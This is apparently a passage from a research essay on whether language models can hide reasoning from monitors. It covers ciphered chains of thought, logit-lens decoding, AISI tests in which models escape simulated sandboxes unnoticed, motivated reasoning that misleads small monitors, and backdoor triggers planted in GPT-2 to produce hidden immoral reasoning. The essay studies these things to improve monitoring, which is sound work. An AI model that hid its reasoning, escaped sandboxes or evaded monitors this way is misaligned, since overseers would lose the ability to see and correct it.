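In the most realistic trial, GPT-4.1 had to write a program with a backdoor, a hidden weakness that a secret input would trigger. The experimenters first fine-tuned it on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning in a cipher. The readers had to find the secret input in its reasoning, and the gap widened with more fine-tuning examples. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 did better than those based on the newer GPT-5. Perhaps models from one family are similar enough to decode some of each other's ciphers, although Anwar and colleagues suggest that stricter safeguards in GPT-5 might also explain the difference.

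The result can depend on the task. ROT-13 changes letters but not digits, so a sentinel could still get the answers to math problems from the enciphered reasoning. The experimenters also inserted a remark about being tested into some of the texts. When the task was to detect that remark, the gap grew sharply as more words were enciphered. An auditor who used only one of these tasks would call the same text harmless or steganographic depending on the task.

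A final trial used loan application data in which every English applicant was rejected and every Welsh applicant was accepted. Training rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for describing English applicants negatively and Welsh applicants positively, and penalized it for mentioning nationality. The trained model then predicted the decisions from its own summaries with about 90 percent accuracy, whereas checking whether income exceeded expenses, the legitimate rule, would have given only 70 percent. But the original model, acting as sentinel, was just as accurate when it read the summaries.

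The normalized gap for these decisions was −1.00 because the sentinel gained twice as much from the summaries as the trained model did, so by this measure nothing was hidden. That agrees with Karpov, who would call the slanted tone dog-whistling rather than steganography. But the result is a poor reason to approve the loan system, because the summaries still helped the model discriminate. A small gap means only that another reader could have picked up the same cue.

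The negative number reflects a more general difficulty, which is that a reader's improvement depends on how well it did beforehand. In the ROT-13 trial, a smaller Qwen model with three billion parameters sometimes gained more from lightly enciphered reasoning than the receiver did from the plain text, because it had more to learn. Suppose a text raises a strong receiver's score from 80 to 95 percent and a weak sentinel's from 50 to 65. The gap is zero, even if the receiver's 15-point gain came from a code and the sentinel's came from the plain words.

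A good sentinel must therefore match the receiver in everything except knowledge of the code, and it isn't obvious where a developer would find one. Another copy of the model would know the code too. The model from before reinforcement learning may not know it, but is probably worse at the task. Another company's model may differ in both its knowledge of the code and its ability at the task.

### Reading the activations

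Unlike a prison warden, a developer also has access to the activations of the model that wrote the text. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (December 2025), Ching Fang and Samuel Marks used them to decode the reasoning of a model that wrote in ROT-13.

They first had to create the model, because none of the four open models they tried would reason coherently in ROT-13 when asked, even about the capital of Hawaii. They took a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, converted its own chains of thought to ROT-13 and fine-tuned it on 85,500 of these examples. They then tested it on 50 questions that take two steps to answer. For example, to name the capital of the home state of America's first female astronaut in space, the model has to find the person, Sally Ride, and then the state, California. Its enciphered reasoning contained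 the right person 73.5 percent of the time and the right state 83.7 percent of the time.

The main tool was the logit lens. A model's last step turns the activations of its top layer into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same step to a lower layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would write if it stopped there. In the upper-middle layers, the result was often English. For instance, while the model was spelling out "Pnyvsbeavn", the lens showed "California". The lens gave the correct translation most reliably at about layer 58 of 80.

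The lens produces a jumble of words, so Fang and Marks removed repetitions and had a small language model turn the rest into a readable paragraph. A larger model then graded how closely the paragraph matched the real reasoning. Paragraphs from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging over nine neighboring layers hardly helped, but keeping only the words the lens showed with high confidence raised the grades considerably.

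This decoding used knowledge of ROT-13 only to choose the layer. Fang and Marks identified layer 58 by comparing the lens's output with the correct English. Someone facing an unknown code would have to try layers one by one until sensible English appeared, which seems feasible for a cipher like this one.

The method might not work on a code that a model developed by itself. The DeepSeek model was trained on translations of its own English reasoning, using a kind of fine-tuning that changes a model only slightly, so it may have kept using English internally and enciphered it near the end of its computation. Fang and Marks warn that a code learned through reinforcement learning might not correspond to English words as neatly.

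Disguised text is also hard to detect with the logit lens, which shows the word a model is about to write. For the tomato advice, it would mostly show words about tomatoes. Finding the hidden message about the lamp would take a different tool, such as a probe, which is a small classifier trained to recognize one chosen property in the activations. But a developer would have to think of lamps before training a probe for "the lamp is on". Methods that examine activations still have one advantage over those that examine only text, because latent computation has to leave some trace in the activations.

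### Testing for the ability

All of these methods test for hidden meaning in text that a model has already written. A developer may want to know earlier whether a model can reason this way, since a model that can't doesn't need elaborate monitoring for it. Asking the model to try isn't enough, because it may refuse, or fail with one prompt and succeed with a better one. A model that is concealing the ability might also fail on purpose.

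In *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (December 4, 2026), Shiromani proposed another approach, based on transfer learning, which is the effect that learning one task has on learning another. For example, someone who plays the violin picks up the viola quickly. Similarly, a model that can already reason inside unrelated text should need less training than other models to do so with a new code. Its speed of learning might reveal an ability it hasn't displayed.

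Such a head start would be easy to misread, because models in Schulz and colleagues' experiments differed widely in how quickly they learned even simple messaging. A model may learn a hidden version of a puzzle quickly because it is good at the puzzle, or at the code. A fair test would need to compare its progress on hidden reasoning with its progress on each of these simpler skills. A slow start would also be inconclusive. When Schulz and colleagues trained Qwen to hide its reasoning about the running sum, the model's accuracy on complete sequences stayed low for thousands of steps and then suddenly rose.

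### How readable current models still are

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and any other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This is broader than the absence of steganography. Even without any hidden code, a model becomes less monitorable if it stops writing down its reasoning or leaves out the incriminating part.

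In May 2026, AISI predicted that monitoring would become less effective unless developers took steps to preserve it. Since then, Taylor and colleagues have tracked the properties that monitoring relies on as new models come out. AISI's researchers measured how much models can work out silently, and also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that recent models are better at leaving content out than earlier ones, but still have difficulty doing so throughout reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly told to omit the content, so the results don't show how often they leave things out in normal use.

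If the reasoning text becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on a model's actions. AISI also tested that situation by having models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. An unidentified newer model, code-named DERWENT, did so in 32 percent of its attempts.

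The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar forecast based on what can increase a model's control over what appears in its chain of thought. They found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both have this effect. Developers now routinely use both methods to build reasoning models. The researchers describe this control as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, since a model that can leave something out doesn't necessarily do so.

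The most direct statement from a developer about hidden reasoning is in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports no evidence of reasoning concealed within ordinary and seemingly unrelated text. Astra could evade the company's monitors, but mainly in tests that instructed it to, and OpenAI infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits AISI's observation that models struggle to keep things out of very long chains of thought. How reassuring the lack of evidence is depends on how OpenAI searched, because a search that relied on reading the text would miss well-disguised reasoning.

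## Could reasoning that reads as moral carry another meaning?

A monitor that looks for bad intentions has little reason to flag text full of concern for other people, so moral language would be a good disguise if a model's reasoning had a second purpose.

Suppose that a clinic has given a patient the wrong dose of a drug, and the patient feels fine. The manager asks a language model whether to tell the patient today or wait for a staff review on Friday. The model advises waiting, and before its answer it writes:

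> The patient has a right to know what happened. But a half-understood account could do harm, and the staff deserve fairness too. Waiting until Friday respects everyone, because by then the clinic can tell the whole truth.

The case is invented. The simplest reading is that the passage is sincere. Sincere here means that the words have their ordinary meanings and that the model produced the advice by weighing these considerations. This doesn't require the model to have feelings, and the advice may still be bad.

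The passage has at least four other possible readings. It could be cover text for a code in which some feature of each sentence records a step in solving an unrelated problem, such as the lamp puzzle.

The words could also have changed meaning. Perhaps this model now uses "harm" to mean anything that might lead to a complaint against the clinic. The passage would then accurately describe its reasoning, but only to someone who knew how the model used the word.

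The model may also have decided to recommend waiting first, then found respectable reasons for it. This could happen if training rewarded the model for advice that managers like and this manager clearly preferred to wait. The text would then contain no code, because every word would have its ordinary meaning.

Finally, the decision could have come from reasoning the model never wrote down. It might have concluded in its activations that the conversation was probably a test and predicted what the testers would like to read. The passage would then have played no part in the decision.

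These claims need different evidence. A sound moral argument can contain a code, and a dishonest one can be free of codes.

### Reading between the lines

The clinic passage fits all four readings, so studying it more closely won't show which is right. Historians of philosophy have argued about a similar problem since Leo Strauss published *Persecution and the Art of Writing* (1941). Strauss thought that many philosophers who risked punishment for their opinions had written books with an edifying teaching in the foreground for most readers and a philosophical one between the lines for careful readers. Unlike Trithemius's book about spirits, these books had no cipher that could prove a reader's interpretation right.

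Strauss imagined a historian in a totalitarian country who doubts the government's account of religion. The historian publishes a long attack on the liberal view, full of quotations and technical terms. In the middle, three or four lively sentences state the liberal case better than the liberals ever did. The censor sees a loyal book, but a bright student notices the change of style and starts to think about the liberal case.

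Strauss knew that this approach invites arbitrary readings, so he proposed rules. A reader must first understand exactly what the author openly states. The book must come from a time when law or custom enforced some orthodoxy. A reader can reasonably suspect a hidden meaning if an able author with a thorough knowledge of the orthodox view contradicts one of its foundations in passing but upholds it everywhere else. When a master of writing makes blunders that "would shame an intelligent high school boy", they are probably deliberate.

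Critics doubt that such rules restrain anybody. Farrell (2024), in *Leo Strauss and Mother Night*, objects that if a thinker may mean the opposite of what he writes, and only initiates can tell when, the initiates can make the history of thought mean whatever they want. An earlier blog post, *What was Leo Strauss up to?* (2003), gives an example. Thucydides's account of Athens's disastrous expedition to Sicily seems to show the harm arrogance does, but Strauss blamed the disaster on commanders who worried too much about disappointing the crowds at home. The post suggests that Strauss was really defending American Cold War policy.

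A critic named Altman used the method against Strauss himself. He took some of Strauss's ambiguous remarks as hints of a hidden, Nazi-inspired attack on liberalism, although Strauss was a Jew who had decided not to return to Germany after Hitler came to power. An article in Policy Review replied that even if Strauss wrote between the lines, this wouldn't show which of his open statements were false. An ambiguous remark has more than one possible meaning, so a reader needs a further reason to prefer the sinister one.

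The same goes for the clinic passage. A reader who expects a self-serving model will notice that "the staff deserve fairness too" protects the clinic, and one who expects a code will notice that each sentence is longer than the one before. Both observations are weak evidence, because a sincere writer could easily have written the same sentences.

A more sympathetic critic, reviewing Arthur Melzer's *Philosophy Between the Lines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds overwhelming evidence that philosophers before the nineteenth century knew and used techniques for hiding meaning. But the critic distinguishes between a hint that the author doesn't quite mean a particular statement and a continuous hidden argument that replaces the visible one. The critic calls such hidden arguments extremely rare and finds no good example of one in Melzer's book.

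It illustrates the difference with two symphonies by Dmitri Shostakovich, who composed under Stalin. The Fifth ends with banal, triumphant chords, which may signal that he didn't mean them, but they don't change how anyone hears the forty minutes before. In the Tenth, a four-note theme made from his initials is thrown about wildly during the final celebration, which makes a listener rethink the whole work.

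The distinction resembles the one between steganographic messaging and steganographic reasoning. A writer can hide a single hint far more easily than a second line of thought, and Schulz and colleagues found a similar gap in models. The causes may be quite different, but in both human and model writing, evidence of a hint is poor evidence of a hidden argument.

Strauss's rules apply only partly to models. The closest thing to an enforced orthodoxy is training that penalizes what a model writes in its reasoning, and a developer can check whether a model was trained this way. The rule about blunders is much less useful because it assumes a writer too skilled to make them by accident. Models produce odd and contradictory sentences for many reasons, including the drift in vocabulary that training can cause.

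Asking the author may not help either. Farrell recalls Howard Campbell, the American in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Mother Night* who broadcasts coded messages in Nazi propaganda. Nobody, including Campbell, knows whether he is really a Nazi or an anti-Nazi. A model's explanation of its reasoning is more text by the same model, so the same doubts apply to it.

But developers can run a model again, which no historian can do with Thucydides. They can change the question, replace a word or stop the model halfway, and see what it does. Each of the four claims predicts a result in these experiments that we wouldn't expect if the model simply meant what it wrote.

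### Moral text as cover for a code

Nobody appears to have tested whether a model can hide coded reasoning in moral text. Schulz and colleagues did not choose any of their cover texts for moral content. Most of their codes changed only the formatting, so they should work about as well in moral text as in other text.

Schulz and colleagues also report that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a model that a company has released for use.

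Moral text might be a slightly better cover than gardening advice, because a writer can often choose which consideration to raise first or which example to use. But the writer has much less freedom than in the packing problem, because a moral argument has to build toward a conclusion, and a reader would notice if its considerations came in a senseless order.

A monitor might also give odd wording a lower suspicion score in a text about rights and fairness than in a recipe. Experimenters could test this quite easily by hiding the same message in both kinds of text and comparing the monitor's scores.

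Evidence for a code rather than sincere moral reasoning would have to show that the exact wording matters for something other than the advice. For example, paraphrasing the clinic passage might leave the advice unchanged but make the model fail at the lamp puzzle. A large steganographic gap on that puzzle would also be evidence of a code. Both tests require someone to guess the hidden problem. The moral content itself isn't evidence either way, because a model writing in code would use it only as cover.

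### Moral words with a changed meaning

The second claim holds only if a word has acquired a stable new meaning. If training rewards a model for avoiding complaints, and the model often writes "harm" when a complaint is likely, training may strengthen that use of the word along with the advice. The word's ordinary meaning would make this change harder, because the model has read the word in its usual sense many times and a person who reads the advice will take it in that sense.

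No study has shown such a change in a moral word. The nearest evidence is from *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which studied how moral language relates to choices. Thirteen models answered six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a case about a broken promise. Another model then assigned each of more than 600 answers to one of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stages concern punishment and self-interest, the middle ones social expectations and rules, and the highest ones abstract principles.

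| Kohlberg stage | Models' answers | People, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 and 6 | 86% | 20% |

The models appealed to high principles whatever the dilemma. Telling them to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models the rhetoric of mature moral thought without the development that normally leads to it.

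Some models also gave high-minded reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage better. This "moral decoupling" was greatest in gpt-oss-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained for reasoning. Most models' reasons and choices were broadly consistent.

The decoupling result is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons rather than actions. One person might keep a promise for fear of being caught breaking it, and another out of respect for persons. Deciding that a choice belongs to a lower stage than its justification therefore takes considerable judgment. The comparison with people is also less surprising given that models learn from books and articles in which writers defend their positions with principles.

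If Kasat and colleagues are right, they have found moral words that are loosely connected to a model's choices, which is different from finding words with a second meaning. Their result suggests a third possibility besides sincerity and hidden meaning, which is that moral language is a habit of style.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) is more favorable to the models. It finds that they have substantial moral knowledge and that, with better prompting, even some smaller ones do well on the four abilities it identifies in moral reasoning. So a model that used "harm" in a private sense would probably still be able to apply the ordinary one. Experimenters could ask it to apply the ordinary sense to a case, then compare the answer with how it used the word in its reasoning.

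Researchers could also write many versions of the clinic case, varying the patient's injury and the chance of a complaint separately. If the model writes about "harm" whenever a complaint is likely, even when nobody could get hurt, and stops doing so when a serious injury would go unnoticed, it is using the word to mean complaints. Another test is to replace "harm" in the passage with "injury to the patient" and let the model continue. The advice should stay the same if the model meant injury, but may change if it meant complaints.

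The model would have to keep using a word in its new sense even when that sense didn't support the answer it favored. If "harm" means "complaints" only when this helps the model reach that answer, then the model is changing the word's meaning to fit its conclusion, which is the third claim.

### Reasons collected for a conclusion

Motivated reasoning means starting from a desired conclusion and collecting justifications for it. People often reason this way, and the claim that models do too is the best supported of the four.

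Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, produced this kind of reasoning by giving a model instructions that conflicted with its training. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, with reinforcement learning in five separate settings. One rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. The others rewarded it for consistently recommending one kind of option, such as a safe choice over a gamble or an immediate benefit over a larger one later. The training required a certain format but did not otherwise directly reward or penalize the reasoning.

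Howe and Carroll then tested each model with a "constitution", a list of principles to work through before answering. These principles asked for the opposite of what training had rewarded. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less, stretching or downplaying them rather than rejecting them. One model was supposed to choose the greatest long-term benefit but took the immediate one, arguing in part that "I may not even need it in a year". Another argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so help to combat racism.

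The researchers measured this by having a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The ratings rose during training in all five settings. One of the researchers also rated 50 examples from a single setting, matching the model's score exactly in 27 cases and coming within one point of it in 46.

In the opposite pairs of settings, a model trained to play safe argued its way around principles that favored risk, and one trained to gamble argued its way around principles that favored safety. So the problem can't be that one set of principles was unusually hard to follow. Four of the five settings also had little to do with ethics, which suggests that moral language isn't special here and that a model uses whatever principles it has been given.

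The next experiment tested whether this reasoning could mislead a monitor, Llama 3 8B without the extra training. The monitor first received only the principles and the final answer, and judged whether the answer followed the principles. It then judged the same case with the reasoning included. Howe and Carroll counted the cases in which it correctly flagged a violation the first time but approved the answer the second time. The number of these cases grew during training on every task.

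When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite served as the monitor, the reasoning misled it far less often, in 0 to 2 of about 60 cases, however long the training had lasted. That is encouraging, but developers often use small monitors because they are fast and cheap. Passing doubtful cases to a larger monitor may not help, since a small monitor misled by the reasoning won't flag the case as doubtful. Developers could instead have a monitor judge the answer both before and after it reads the reasoning, and treat a changed verdict as a warning. This would cause some false alarms, because good reasons can change a verdict too.

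Howe and Carroll stress that motivated reasoning can be faithful. The text can match the process that produced the answer even if that process was biased towards a conclusion. In the clinic case, the model might really have reasoned from the patient's rights to the risk of harm and then to fairness for the staff. The bias would lie in which thoughts came up, since the model never considered that the patient might need a blood test before Friday.

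If so, the passage hides nothing. Paraphrasing it wouldn't change the model's advice or anything else the model does, and two equally capable readers would learn the same amount from it. But a perfect transcript of the model's reasoning would still mislead the manager. A defense lawyer's speech is similar. Every sentence may be true, but the lawyer knew the conclusion before looking at the evidence.

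The experiment probably exaggerates how easily this happens. All of the training examples pushed the model in one direction, which no developer would do on purpose. In the four settings about choices, the prompt also asked the model which answer it thought was right before it went through the principles, which invites it to justify that answer afterward. When Howe and Carroll simply told the models to follow the principles, the models generally complied more, but in most settings their compliance still fell during training, though less smoothly. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, and none of the tasks required long reasoning.

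To favor this claim over sincerity, experimenters can change what the model is suspected of wanting and leave the moral facts alone. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, did this with multiple-choice questions. They asked each question with and without a hint towards one of the options and compared the answers. With a hint towards B, the main outcomes are these:

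| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Motivated |
| A | A | Resistant |
| B | B | Aligned |

The first and third rows end with the same answer and may contain equally good arguments for it. They can be told apart only by the answer the model gives without the hint. In the clinic example, experimenters could mention in one version that the manager would rather wait and in another that she would rather tell the patient today. A sincere model should give the same advice in both versions. If the advice instead follows her wishes each time, with fluent moral reasons that never mention them, those reasons didn't determine the advice.

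Mirtaheri and Belkin tested three models with four to eight billion parameters. The hint was an expert's remark, an earlier answer that the model seemed to have given, or a label in the question's formatting. The models switched answers most often when they had to explain an answer they had apparently already given. They followed hints least often on algebra and much more often on common-sense questions. Moral dilemmas are probably more like common-sense questions, since no calculation shows that an answer is wrong.

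They then trained probes on the models' activations to predict whether a model would switch, using only cases in which the reasoning didn't mention the hint. A probe applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading all of it, and a probe applied at the end did better.

The early probe might be detecting uncertainty rather than a decision made before the reasoning began, because a model that is unsure of the answer is easier to sway. Detecting the hint with a probe is also poor evidence that the hint influenced the answer. In two of the three models, a probe could usually identify the option the hint favored even when the model hadn't followed the hint.

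The experimenters knew what the hint was because they had put it there. When a model gives moral advice in ordinary use, someone has to guess what might be biasing it before testing for it. A bias nobody thinks of would affect every version of the question equally, so the test would miss it.

### Moral answers and unwritten reasoning

The fourth claim concerns reasoning that never appears as text. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) studied this in a continuous thought model, which feeds its activations back in as its next input instead of writing a word at every step. Readers see only the answer. Ramjee tried to build a model that would reason immorally in these unwritten steps and still give moral answers.

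The training material, MoralChain, contains 12,000 short social scenarios. Each describes a situation, what a person intends to do and the relevant norm, along with a moral and an immoral action. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote two five-step lines of reasoning for every scenario. One considers the norm and ends with the moral action, while the other considers deception and harmful options but may end with either action.

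Ramjee trained GPT-2 on these examples with two artificial trigger words. The first was meant to start immoral reasoning, and the second to let that reasoning affect the answer. The reasoning was written out at first, and Ramjee then replaced the written steps one by one with unwritten ones during training. The table shows how the finished model answered 1,000 new scenarios.

| Trigger in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Answer in training | Moral answers in the test |
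|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| First only | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| Second only | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

GPT-4o classified the answers and matched the known labels about 92 percent of the time, so the small differences between the first three rows could be due to classification errors. The model with only the first trigger looked almost as moral as the model with no trigger, judging by its answers alone.

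The activations did differ. Ramjee trained probes to distinguish cases with both triggers from cases with only the second, where the answers are very different. Ramjee then tested them on distinguishing the first trigger alone from no trigger, where the answers are nearly the same. The probes were right 89.4 percent of the time at the first of six unwritten steps, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but their accuracy fell at every step, to 58.3 percent at the last. A monitor should therefore look at the early steps. Ramjee describes the pattern as planning and then suppressing, with immoral reasoning that appears early and fades as the model settles on a moral answer.

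The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. In both comparisons, one side contains the first trigger and the other doesn't, so a probe could succeed by picking up a trace of that word in the activations, whether or not the model was reasoning immorally. Such a trace might well fade from step to step. Ramjee's design prevents the probes from relying on the second trigger, but not on the first. A better test would teach the model two different words that both start immoral reasoning, train the probe on one and test it on the other.

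The answers also don't prove that the model reasoned immorally when it saw only the first trigger. Ramjee counts a model as "armed" if adding the second trigger makes it answer immorally. A model could pass that test by checking whether both triggers are present, without reasoning immorally when one is missing. The main reason to expect immoral reasoning after the first trigger alone is that the model had learned to write it out before it stopped writing out the steps.

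Ramjee also acknowledges that GPT-2 has only 124 million parameters, that the behavior was planted, and that larger models may represent such things differently. At most, the experiment shows that a model can be built to give moral answers after immoral reasoning. It doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such a model. The model in the experiment gave moral answers without any visible reasoning, whereas the clinic model also wrote a moral argument.

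For a model that writes its reasoning, experimenters could first test whether the text affects the answer by deleting the clinic passage, or replacing it with an argument for telling the patient today, and then letting the model answer. If it still recommends waiting, it probably didn't need the passage. That result wouldn't be enough to favor the fourth claim, because the model may have weighed the patient's interests in its activations and then written an honest account of that reasoning.

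The experimenters would also need evidence that something other than the considerations in the passage decided the answer. If they suspected that the model had classified the conversation as a test, they could look for that classification in its activations, weaken it and ask again. If the answer changed from "wait" to "tell the patient today" while the facts about the patient stayed the same, it would be hard to explain the change by those considerations alone.
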